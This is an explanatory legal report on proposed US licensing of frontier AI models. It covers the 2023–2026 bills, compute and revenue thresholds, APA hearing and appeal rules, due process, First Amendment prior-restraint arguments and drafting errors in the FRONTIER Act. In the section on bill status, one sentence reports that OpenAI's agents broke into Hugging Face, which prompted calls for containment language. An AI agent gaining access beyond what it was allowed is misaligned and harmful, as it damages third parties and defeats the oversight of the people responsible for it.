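# Criteria, Hearings and Appeals in Proposed US Licensing of Frontier AI

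## The proposals and the law that governs license decisions

Licensing of frontier AI is proposed US regulation that would require developers to get federal permission before training or releasing their most capable models. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capability, and the bills usually identify it by the amount of computation used to train it. Here, a license is any permission that an agency can grant, refuse, suspend or revoke, whatever a statute calls it. Federal agencies have long licensed nuclear reactors and national banks, so the law on how an agency may grant or withdraw permission is old and fairly well developed. No federal license for AI models exists, but since 2023 members of Congress and one advocacy group have written texts that would create one, or something close to one.

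### The proposals, 2023 to 2026

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, who led a Senate subcommittee on technology and the law, proposed a licensing system in September 2023. Under their one-page framework, published by the Office of Senator Blumenthal, developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and of models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition, would register with an independent oversight body. Licenses would require developers to maintain programs for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting. The body could audit companies seeking licenses. The framework does not specify whether the body could refuse a license to a company that had all four programs in place.

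The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, drafted two model acts, complete bills for licensing frontier AI that it offered to members of Congress for adoption. They are the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 and the Responsible AI Act of 2025. The group's *Model Legislation* (2025) says the 2025 act includes a dedicated government office, emergency powers, hardware monitoring, changes to civil liability, and permits based on independent private audits.

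In December 2024 Senator Mitt Romney introduced S. 5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, with two Democrats, a fellow Republican and an independent. The bill would set up a review office in the Commerce Department. Before deploying a frontier model, a developer would have to test it for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks and notify the office. The Under Secretary in charge could then review the model and prohibit its deployment.

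In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which, unlike their earlier proposal, did not include a license. It in effect deferred the decision on licensing until after the first test results. The Energy Department would run a testing program, and nobody could deploy a covered model without taking part and handing over code, training data or model weights on request. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary of Energy would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress, including licensing requirements.

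The longest text is H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House in July 2026. It grew out of a 269-page discussion draft. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), its authors split up the draft because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight committees. The FRONTIER Act licenses private assessors, called independent verification organizations, and requires the very largest developers to hire one. It also lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

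The most recent proposal is known only from press reporting. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report of September 2026 on talks among Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would place a duty of care on AI developers and let the government block the release of certain models it judges unsafe. A company could challenge the block in federal court. The negotiators had not published any text and were still arguing over how much power the government should hold and who should run the safety tests.

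| Proposal | Who would decide | What needs permission, or what the government may stop | Criteria | Hearing | Emergency powers | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, 2023 | Independent oversight body | Developing sophisticated general-purpose models, or models for high-risk uses | Four required programs; no test for approval | None | None | None |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, 2024 | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Safety | Deployment, which the Under Secretary may prohibit after notice and review | Yes | None; the developer gets an explanation and may request a second review | None | To the Secretary of Commerce; no clause on courts |
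| 2025 model act | Dedicated government office | Activities that need a permit | Permits rest on private audits | Not in the sponsor's summary | Yes | Not in the sponsor's summary |
| Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 | Secretary of Energy runs the tests; nobody approves | Deployment without taking part in testing is unlawful | None | None | None | None |
| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security (assessors); Secretary of Commerce (emergency orders) | Acting as an assessor; the Secretary may also suspend development, deployment or internal use | Yes, for both decisions | Yes, on emergency orders | Yes | Federal court in Washington, D.C., for final emergency orders |
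| Senate draft, September 2026 (press report only) | Not reported | Release of certain models judged unsafe | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Challenge in federal court |

### Where the bills stood in early December 2026

Congress has enacted none of these proposals. On December 2, states were still acting "in the absence of comprehensive federal legislation" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

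A bill lapses if it has not become law by the end of the Congress in which it was introduced. The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act lapsed in January 2025, about two weeks after its introduction. The Risk Evaluation Act and the FRONTIER Act will lapse on January 3, 2027, unless they become law first. The Risk Evaluation Act went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced.

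The FRONTIER Act has had the most activity. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) dates its introduction to July 23 and lists five original cosponsors. The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pressed for a committee vote in September and for added language on containing AI systems. Saxena reports that on September 17 Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought the parts of the package could be combined into one bill for a floor vote in December.

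Then the midterm elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January. On November 19 Trahan released a section-by-section summary of a revised bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) describes three changes that bear on licensing or state law: stronger state laws would survive, independent verification would expand, and federal officials could order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards. The last change would matter a good deal for hearing rights, because the July text lets the Commerce Department halt or restrict a model only when catastrophe is imminent, while an order to correct safeguards, as described, would not require imminent catastrophe. But the description comes from a press account of a summary, and Trahan had not released the full text by November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group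 CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), citing Politico in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, add that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not signed on to the changes. It is unclear whether the November hearing took place. The late-November accounts describe a bill under revision, so a December floor vote on the July text looks unlikely. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects both parties in the next Congress to be interested in rules for frontier models but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government.

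Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, a new proposal that is still a framework without bill text, would go further than any of the bills. It would require AI companies to hold federal charters and renew them every ten years. Broadband Breakfast reports that companies worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress, and that federal inspectors could order emergency shutdowns.

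The laws enacted so far are state laws, and they work mainly through disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and creates an oversight office, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. According to Broadband Breakfast's summary, none of the three requires a state license to release a model.

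### Licenses, tests and powers to stop

The proposals called "AI licensing" differ in who bears the burden of government inaction. Under a true developer license, such as the permit in the Center for AI Policy's 2025 act, a company must wait for the agency's answer, whereas under a power to stop it may go ahead until the agency acts. The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act is closer to a power to stop than its review office might suggest. The developer must give notice, and the Under Secretary then has 90 days to finish a review, but the penalties for unlawful deployment apply only to a model that the Under Secretary has already prohibited. No clause expressly requires the developer to wait during the review, though regulations might require it, since the bill lets the Secretary set timelines.

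A mandatory test leaves the developer to decide whether to release its model. Under the Risk Evaluation Act, a company that takes part in the program and supplies what the Energy Department requests may deploy its model even if the results are alarming. The bill sets no passing grade and does not define when a company has finished "participating". A slow testing program could therefore delay a release almost as effectively as a refusal, and the developer would have no decision to appeal.

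The FRONTIER Act would have the Under Secretary license the verification organizations that examine developers, and revoke those licenses on listed grounds. The developers themselves would hold no license. An assessor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary would then decide whether to issue an emergency order, so a critical assessment would not automatically take a model off the market.

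### What the APA counts as a license

These distinctions have legal effects because of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 statute that sets defaults for how federal agencies make rules, decide cases and defend their actions in court. Congress may write different procedures into a licensing statute, but under section 559 of title 5 of the US Code, a later law displaces the APA only where it does so expressly. If an AI bill has no clause on hearings or appeals, the APA usually supplies the procedure, though it may give developers less protection than they would like.

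Section 551(8) defines a license broadly, as the whole or part of an agency "permit, certificate, approval, registration, charter, membership, statutory exemption or other form of permission". Section 551(9) defines licensing as the agency's process for granting, renewing, denying, suspending, revoking, limiting or attaching conditions to a license. Because the test is whether an agency gives permission, a drafter cannot avoid these provisions by calling the license a certificate.

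The developer permit in the 2025 model act and the assessor's license in the FRONTIER Act both clearly meet the APA's definition of a license in section 551(8), provided that a federal agency issues them. The FRONTIER Act's registration clause is a harder case. It bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model unless they have a current disclosure statement on file and have paid a fee. Section 551(8) lists "registration", but the list ends with "other form of permission", which suggests that a registration counts when an agency can withhold it. The bill gives the Under Secretary no express power to reject a complete statement. A court would probably treat the clause as a filing duty rather than a license, though the APA's wording could support either reading.

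An emergency order under the same bill is easier to classify. It suspends an activity for which the developer never held a license, so the APA's special protections for license holders, in section 558(c), most likely do not apply, and the developer has to rely on the bill's own procedures. The APA's definition of "license" also includes charters, but its definition of an agency excludes Congress, so any of Jayapal's charters that Congress itself approved would fall outside the APA.

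### General rules and individual decisions

Agencies make law in two ways, and most of the bills rely on both. In rulemaking, an agency adopts a standard for everyone in a category. Section 553 of the APA normally requires it to publish a proposal, take written public comments and explain the final rule. In adjudication, the agency applies the law to a named party and issues an order. The APA's definition of an order includes licensing, so every grant or refusal of a license is an adjudication, even when there is no trial-like hearing. The APA requires such a hearing only if another statute calls for a decision "on the record after opportunity for an agency hearing", or uses similar words.

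The FRONTIER Act illustrates the usual split between general rules and individual decisions. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write rules on what a developer's risk framework must contain and how assessors qualify for licenses. Decisions on applicants and emergency orders would follow, case by case.

Due process rights depend on the same distinction. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the Supreme Court required a hearing for landowners whom the city had charged individually for paving a street. Seven years later, in *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization*, it required none when Colorado raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver, because people affected by such a broad rule can seek a remedy through the political process. An AI developer would therefore have no constitutional right to a personal hearing on a general testing standard, even though only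 a handful of companies might be covered. It could still comment on the proposed rule and sue over the final one.

The Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1947) that an agency may largely choose how much to do by rule, unless Congress has chosen for it. A clear rule can remove the need for a hearing on an issue. In *United States v. Storer Broadcasting Co.* (1956), the communications statute gave applicants for a broadcast license a hearing before denial, but the Federal Communications Commission had capped by rule the number of stations one company could own. The Court allowed the commission to reject applicants over the cap without a hearing, as long as they could request a waiver and give reasons. The drawback for AI is that the agency would have to know enough to write such a rule, and to rewrite it as models change.

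### Due process and the Mathews factors

The Fifth Amendment may require a hearing even where a statute does not. It forbids the federal government to deprive anyone of liberty or property without due process of law, which usually means notice and a chance to respond. A court first has to find a protected interest. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), the Supreme Court held that a property interest requires a legitimate claim of entitlement, generally created by a statute or other rule, and not just a hope or a need. A license already in force commonly qualifies. The Court had already applied due process to driver's licenses in *Bell v. Burson* (1971), where Georgia had suspended a clergyman's license after an accident without considering whether he was at fault.

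Courts weigh three factors from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide how much procedure is due. The first is the private interest that the government's action affects. The second is the risk that existing procedures will produce a mistaken deprivation, and the probable value of additional or substitute safeguards. The third is the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

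In Mathews v. Eldridge, the Social Security Administration had stopped George Eldridge's disability payments after a review on paper, with a full hearing available only later. The Court found that sufficient for three reasons. Disability benefits, unlike welfare, did not depend on financial need, so a wrongful interruption was likely to do less harm. The agency relied mostly on written medical reports, which an oral hearing would not have made much more reliable. And a hearing before every termination would have cost the government a great deal. The outcome of this test depends on the facts, so its application to a suspended AI model is unsettled even though the rule itself is settled. No court has weighed a developer's interest in a frontier model against an agency's claim of catastrophic risk.

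### Final agency action and arbitrary-and-capricious review

A developer that loses before the agency can normally sue under the APA only after final agency action (section 704), unless another statute allows earlier review. Under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), an action is final if it completes the agency's decision-making, rather than being tentative or intermediate, and determines rights or obligations or has other legal consequences. A letter requesting more test data would ordinarily fail the first requirement. A signed prohibition on deployment appears to meet both, but the timing is less certain if a bill provides an appeal inside the department, as the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act does.

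Congress can also decide by statute which agency actions count as final. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional emergency order is not final agency action, even though it takes effect as soon as the Secretary serves it on the developer. Until the final order is issued, courts can review only constitutional claims.

Once in court, the developer usually has to show that the decision was "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law", the standard in section 706 of the APA. The FRONTIER Act repeats this standard for final emergency orders. The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), in which the Supreme Court struck down the withdrawal of a rule on airbags and automatic seat belts because the regulator had not considered requiring airbags alone. An agency fails the test if it relied on factors that Congress did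 not intend it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence, or reached a result too implausible to be explained by expertise or a difference of view. Judges do not decide whether they would have licensed the model themselves, but they do interpret the statute, and since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) they no longer defer to an agency's reading merely because the text is ambiguous.

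The record a court reviews matters as much as the standard it applies. In *Camp v. Pitts* (1973), the Comptroller of the Currency, the federal bank regulator, had refused an application for a new national bank with only a brief explanation. The Supreme Court held that judges should review the refusal on the material that had been before the Comptroller, not hold a new trial on whether the town needed another bank. If his explanation was too thin to review, they should obtain a fuller one from him. An AI developer that wins because the agency's explanation was inadequate would usually get a second decision from the same agency, and might still have no license in the meantime.

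## Choosing which acts need a license

To build and release a frontier model, a developer assembles a cluster of chips, trains the model on it, stores the resulting weights (the learned numbers that make the model work), and gives customers or the public access. A licensing statute can require permission at any of these stages. An early requirement may prevent a dangerous model from being built, but the agency has only a plan to judge. If the statute requires permission only for release, the agency can test a finished model, but by then a thief may have copied the weights or the company may have been using the model internally for months.

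### From the chip cluster to release

The 2024 model act would require four permits for the most worrying systems, one each for hardware, training, holding model weights and deployment. The details here come from *RTFB* (2024), a clause-by-clause reading of the act by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Each permit is narrow. The hardware permit covers one collection of chips, and the weights permit covers one set of weights. A deployment permit covers the final version of a model and a specific set of users, so a substantial change to either requires a new application.

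Mowshowitz accepted the logic of separate permits but worried about how many a company would need in ordinary business. A developer that wanted to add a feature missing from its training application would have to apply again, and the act leaves unclear what counts as a "feature". Developers could file a fast-track form of under two pages for uses such as weather forecasting, fraud detection and image generation. He objected that a company's declared use is a poor guide to what the underlying system can do.

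The two Senate bills, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act and the Risk Evaluation Act, concentrate on deployment, which they define as releasing, selling or otherwise providing access to a model outside the developer's custody, including by open-source release. Read literally, this definition would cover giving an outside laboratory access to a model for safety testing. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by excluding access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model.

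The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act also has a timing problem, because it covers only a model that "is accessible to users in the United States", yet its review is meant to happen before anyone outside the company has access. A court would probably read the phrase to include models the developer is about to make accessible. A drafter could avoid the argument by writing "will be accessible".

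A deployment trigger also misses models that a company keeps for itself. The Risk Evaluation Act forbids only deployment, although its duty to take part in testing begins earlier, because a covered developer includes anyone who takes steps to start a training run. The FRONTIER Act's registration duty applies to developing and operating a model as well as deploying one, and its emergency orders can stop internal use.

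### Compute, revenue and spending thresholds

The Blumenthal–Hawley framework uses the labels "sophisticated general-purpose" and "high-risk," with one example of each and no numbers. That is enough for an outline, but a statute with penalties would have to be more specific, because due process requires a law to give fair notice of what it forbids.

The later texts mostly base the threshold on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The threshold is usually 10^26 operations.

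| Text | Act that triggers the main duty | Compute threshold | Other tests | Who may change the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, 2023 | Developing a covered model | None | "Sophisticated general-purpose", or used in high-risk situations | Not addressed |
| 2024 model act | Assembling hardware, training, holding weights, deploying | 10^24 for registration and monthly tests | Dangerous or near-frontier capabilities, for permits | The new agency, which reviews the permit thresholds yearly |
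| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, 2024 | Deployment | Above 10^26 | General-purpose, or designed for listed sensitive subjects; accessible in the US | Congress; Commerce may recommend changes |
| Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 | Starting a training run (testing); deployment (prohibition) | Above 10^26 | None | Energy proposes; Congress must enact a joint resolution |
| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | Deployment for the lowest tier; also development and operation for large developers | Above 10^26, as its sponsors explain it | Revenue and AI spending, for the upper tiers | Commerce, upward only |

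The 2024 model act would use compute as an easy first filter but require permits based on capability. According to Mowshowitz, a system below the 10^24 compute threshold in its final training run starts out as "low-concern", with no restrictions. At the threshold, the developer would have to register its training plan in advance and test the system every month. If the system scored 80 percent on any of certain benchmarks, the developer would have to stop training and report it, because the system would now be "high-concern" and need permits.

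Some older models show how far apart the two thresholds are. Details that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported about its V3 model put the main training run at roughly 3 × 10^24 operations, which is above the 2024 model act's first threshold but about one-thirtieth of the federal bills' threshold. Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 for the largest Llama 3.1 model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, has estimated GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 and xAI's Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26. GPT-4, the one model that Blumenthal and Hawley named in 2023, would therefore probably fall outside the bill they introduced in 2025.

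The leading developers rarely publish this figure for their newer models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported in October 2025 that outside analysts thought only a few models, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, exceeded the same threshold in California's SB 53, and expected other major labs to cross it soon. Judging from that trend, the largest labs' flagship models have very likely crossed it by late 2026. The Carnegie Endowment also cautioned that models below the threshold are not necessarily free of risk, and gave DeepSeek's latest models as an example.

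The FRONTIER Act adds two financial tests to its compute threshold. Over the previous 36 months, a "large" developer and its affiliates must have had more than $50 million in gross revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Trahan's office, every frontier developer would have to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model. Large developers would also need a risk framework, an annual audit and registration, and very large ones would have to retain an independent verification organization.

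Cybersecurity Dive reported that the earlier discussion draft defined large developers as those with annual revenue above $500 million. The new test covers a young company that has raised billions but has modest sales, but it still does not cover a company with no sales. Because a developer must meet both the spending and revenue tests, a laboratory could spend $10 billion on a model for its own research and remain in the lowest tier. If the purpose is to reach dangerous models, it is hard to see why revenue should be a separate requirement, since a spending test alone would protect small companies.

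The main alternative to compute is to define models by what they can do. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, lists capability metrics and deployment context alongside technical inputs as possible elements of a definition. The federal government has already tried capability wording. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, quotes a 2026 federal description of covered models as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". This wording needs no amendment as the technology advances, but a developer cannot tell before training whether its model will be covered. Compute is a crude measure, but a developer can calculate it before spending money on training.

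### Who may move the threshold

Any fixed computing threshold will become outdated, since better algorithms let developers get the same capability from less computation. Under the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could only recommend changes to Congress, at least every two years. The Risk Evaluation Act would let the Energy Secretary propose a broader or narrower definition by rule, but the rule would take effect only after Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. That procedure is constitutionally safe because the resolution must pass both chambers and go to the President. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that a single chamber could not override an executive decision.

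The 2024 model act leans toward stricter coverage. Its administrator would review the thresholds for high-concern systems by September 1 each year and fix any that were inadequate. Mowshowitz thought the agency should also have to drop any threshold that no longer made sense.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could by regulation raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds, but not lower them. Yet the same subsection requires the Under Secretary to set each threshold at the level best calculated to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower a compute threshold. If the agency found that a dangerous model could be trained with 10^25 operations, it could publish that finding in the review it conducts every two years, but would then have to wait for Congress to lower the threshold.

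The Constitution probably does not require the one-way limit. Congress may delegate decisions about the threshold if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, and the Supreme Court kept that test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) when it upheld the fund that subsidizes telephone and internet service. The FRONTIER Act's criteria would very likely satisfy the test even if the agency could move the threshold both ways. The limit is a political choice, and it assures small developers that an agency will not extend the law to them.

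### Drafting errors in the posted FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act text that Trahan's office posted defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than "10✖26" operations. As printed, that is 10 times 26, or 260 operations. A phone can perform that many in far less than a millionth of a second, so every foundation model would qualify. The error would hurt small developers most. They would still be kept out of the upper tiers by the money tests, but the transparency report and the emergency orders apply to every frontier developer.

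The posted text also numbers its definitions from (1) to (22), but other clauses refer to them by letter. The definition of a frontier developer, for example, points to "subsection (l)", which does not exist. The letters follow the order of the numbers, since *l* is the twelfth letter and paragraph (12) defines a frontier model. California's SB 53, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, has lettered definitions, very similar wording and a correctly printed 10^26. The drafters probably started from a lettered text and did not update the references when they changed the format.

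Two less obvious problems could matter more, because a court could not dismiss them as printing errors. One is that SB 53 covers a developer that has used "or intends to use" the threshold amount of computing power, while the FRONTIER Act omits the words about intention. A company halfway through its first large training run could therefore argue that it has not yet trained, or begun to train, a model that meets the threshold, and that the Secretary cannot order it to stop.

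The second problem is the FRONTIER Act's definition of "affiliate", which covers only companies that control one another, or are under common control, "through" an intermediary. A parent that owns its AI subsidiary directly has no intermediary, so on a literal reading its revenue would not count toward the subsidiary's. A company worth a trillion dollars could then keep its model developer out of the upper tiers. Using "directly or indirectly", the usual wording in corporate statutes, would fix this.

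Courts correct clerical errors in statutes, but only when both the mistake and the intended meaning are clear. In *U.S. National Bank of Oregon v. Independent Insurance Agents of America* (1993), the Supreme Court disregarded misplaced quotation marks that would have removed a 1916 banking provision from the law. In *Lamie v. United States Trustee* (2004), by contrast, it declined to add a word that seemed to be missing from the Bankruptcy Code, because the sentence, though awkward, had a plain meaning. The Class Action Fairness Act of 2005 gave parties "not less than 7 days" to seek an appeal when Congress evidently meant not more than seven. The Ninth and Tenth Circuits read "less" as "more", judges elsewhere objected, and Congress rewrote the clause in 2009.

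A court would very probably read "10✖26" as 10^26. The literal figure is absurd as a definition of the frontier, and the summary from Representative Trahan's office prints the threshold with a proper exponent. The correction would also narrow the law, so no developer could complain that a judge had extended a penalty to it. The lettered references have only one plausible set of targets. But a court might well leave Congress to restore the missing words about intention and direct ownership, because the text makes sense without them, which brings it closer to *Lamie*.

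The posted file is dated July 22, 2026, the day before the bill was introduced. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) links to the official print, which is the version to check and quote before relying on any of these points. Future drafters could avoid losing an exponent by writing out the threshold with all its zeros, as the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act does.

### The charge of prior restraint

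When the Center for AI Policy published its 2024 model act, Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called it "an outlandish, unprecedented, and abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". Mowshowitz quoted the remark and treated it as the kind of alarm libertarian groups raise about every such bill. The quoted remark includes no legal argument, but one can be made from the case law, and parts of it are strong.

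A prior restraint is a government measure that stops speech before it happens rather than punishing it afterwards. The classic examples are a court order against publishing and a rule against publishing without a license. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and repeated that any prior restraint carries a heavy presumption against its validity. The presumption is not absolute. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Court had suggested that the government could stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships. In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), a federal trial judge blocked a magazine article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so no appeals court ruled on it.

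A developer that used this argument against an AI license would first have to show that the licensed act is speech or closely tied to it, and then that the licensing scheme lacks the safeguards the First Amendment requires.

On the first point, developers rely on two cases about encryption software from the 1990s, when federal export rules required a license to post such software online. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written as a graduate student. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel held that source code can be expression, because programmers use it to communicate ideas, and that requiring an export license was an unlawful prior restraint. The full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules and the rehearing never took place. The opinion is often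 cited but has no force as precedent.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor wanted to post encryption programs for a course on computers and the law. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, but told the trial court to weigh what the code does when it runs and to apply intermediate scrutiny. That test requires the government to show that a rule serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and restricts no more speech than necessary. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit also treated code as speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did.

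Model weights are a harder case than source code. A programmer can learn an idea by reading source code, but nobody can read a file of several hundred billion numbers that way, and its main use is to run a machine. But researchers do study and modify weights, and the Supreme Court held in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), a case about pharmacy sales data, that creating and sharing information is speech. None of these decisions involved weights, so any answer about how courts would treat them is a prediction.

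Courts have begun to hear cases about model outputs. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued a chatbot company after her son's suicide, and the company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the suit partly on First Amendment grounds. The judge declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech, although she allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive speech. This was a trial judge's ruling on an early motion, and it does not bind other courts.

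### Conduct and national security

The first of the government's two main replies is that the license regulates conduct, either running an industrial process or supplying a tool that can help someone build a weapon. *Corley* supports this. The reply weakens when the agency's decision depends on what a model tells people. Under the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, the reviewer asks whether the developer has done enough to prevent "outputs" that pose chemical, biological or other listed risks, and the Act covers some models because their makers designed them to produce outputs about biology or chemistry. A developer would say that this singles out subjects of speech, which normally triggers strict scrutiny, the hardest test for a law to pass. That argument is much weaker against a rule about securing weights against theft.

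The second reply is national security, which *TikTok v. Garland* (2025) strengthened. Congress had barred American companies from distributing or hosting TikTok unless its Chinese parent, ByteDance, sold it. The Supreme Court assumed, without deciding, that the law burdened speech, and applied intermediate scrutiny because the concern about China collecting Americans' data was unrelated to what users said. It unanimously upheld the law and gave substantial weight to the government's predictions about risks that had not yet materialized. The government will probably ask for the same deference on weapons risks from AI.

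TikTok still differs from a licensing case. Congress had named the company, the problem was foreign control, and ByteDance could remove the restriction by selling the app. No official decided app by app whether the public could have access. The Court also stressed that its holding was narrow. The case is therefore most useful for defending the purpose of an AI license and offers little guidance on the procedure for granting one.

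### The Freedman and Thomas safeguards

The leading case on procedure is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman showed a film in Baltimore without first submitting it to the state's board of censors, and the Supreme Court reversed his conviction. It held that a censorship system must include certain protections:

- The censor must go to court and prove that the speech is unprotected.
- Any restraint before the court rules must last only for a short, fixed period.
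- The court must decide promptly.

*Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) applied a looser rule. Chicago required a permit for park events with more than fifty people, and a group campaigning to legalize marijuana argued that the city had to follow *Freedman*. The Court disagreed because the park district was coordinating the use of space and did not review what anyone planned to say. A content-neutral permit system needs only effective review in court and adequate standards to guide the official. Chicago's ordinance listed the grounds for refusal, set deadlines and required written reasons.

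Whether a court applies *Thomas* or *Freedman* could decide a challenge to an AI license. *Thomas* fits better if the agency asks whether the applicant's data center is secure. If the agency reads a model's answers and decides whether the public may have them, a developer has a serious argument that *Freedman* applies. The 2024 model act might fail even the looser *Thomas* rule. Under its scoring rubrics, as Mowshowitz describes them, the agency could count an applicant's reputation, and the act leaves most of the criteria to be written later. Rules adopted before the first licensing decision could fix part of this problem.

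The weakness of the Risk Evaluation Act is its open-ended testing. If publishing weights is speech, the Energy Department could delay that speech indefinitely without ever refusing permission, and neither line of cases would easily allow that.

### Publishing weights and running a cluster

The hardware permit is the easiest of the permits in the 2024 model act to defend. A training cluster is a building full of chips, and running it communicates nothing to anyone. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a mayor's open-ended power to license newspaper boxes, but it distinguished general rules such as building permits, which have no close connection to expression. A developer would cite in response *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), which struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers use. That argument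 has some force if the license covers only clusters for training language models, but little if the same rule applies to any data center above a certain size.

The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act already has a similar rule, but only for reporting. Owners would have to disclose the location of data centers that are for training covered models and have a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. At full capacity, such a data center would perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days.

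A license to publish weights is much more open to a First Amendment challenge. It restricts publication itself, so the developer is in about the same position as Bernstein was with his encryption program. People who want to study the weights can also claim an interest in receiving them. A company that offers its model only as an online service falls somewhere in between, because it keeps the weights and the government can say it is regulating a commercial product. But the government's safety argument is also strongest for publication, because nobody can recall weights once others have copied them.

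The Commerce Department's own AI licensing rule did not cover published weights. Issued in January 2025, the rule required a license to export the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The requirement applied to closed-weight models, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's summary, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, so no court tested it.

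A drafter who wants to license the publication of weights should therefore assume that *Freedman* applies, and so include a deadline counted in days and require the agency to go to court if it wants to keep the weights unpublished for longer. The drafter could also put that license in its own section and add a severability clause, which directs courts to keep the rest of a statute if they strike down one part. The hardware and training licenses could then survive a ruling against the license to publish.

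## Writing the criteria for approval

A licensing statute has to specify what the agency may consider and what it must do afterwards. The AI proposals mostly cover the first and often leave the second open. Gun licensing has useful terms for the second. Under a "shall-issue" law, officials must grant a license to anyone who meets the stated conditions, while under a "may-issue" law they can still refuse an applicant who does.

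### Lists of required programs

The Blumenthal–Hawley framework has the shortest standard. A developer would register information about its models and maintain programs for risk management, testing, data governance and incident reporting.

These conditions apply to the company's procedures, not the model itself. A developer could test its model, find that it gives useful help with making a nerve agent, file the result properly and still meet the requirement for a pre-deployment testing program.

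To turn the outline into a statute, a drafter would have to decide whether a program must exist or must also be adequate. An agency can check from documents that a program exists. If the statute requires an "adequate" program, somebody has to define adequacy, and the framework's audit power becomes much more important. The drafter would also have to choose between "shall issue" and "may issue".

### The 2024 model act's scoring system

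The 2024 model act would create an agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, to score each application. According to Mowshowitz's clause-by-clause reading, the scoring factors differ for each of the four permits.

| Permit | What the agency would score |
|---|---|
| Hardware | Checks on customers' identities and control over their use; cybersecurity; protection against physical theft |
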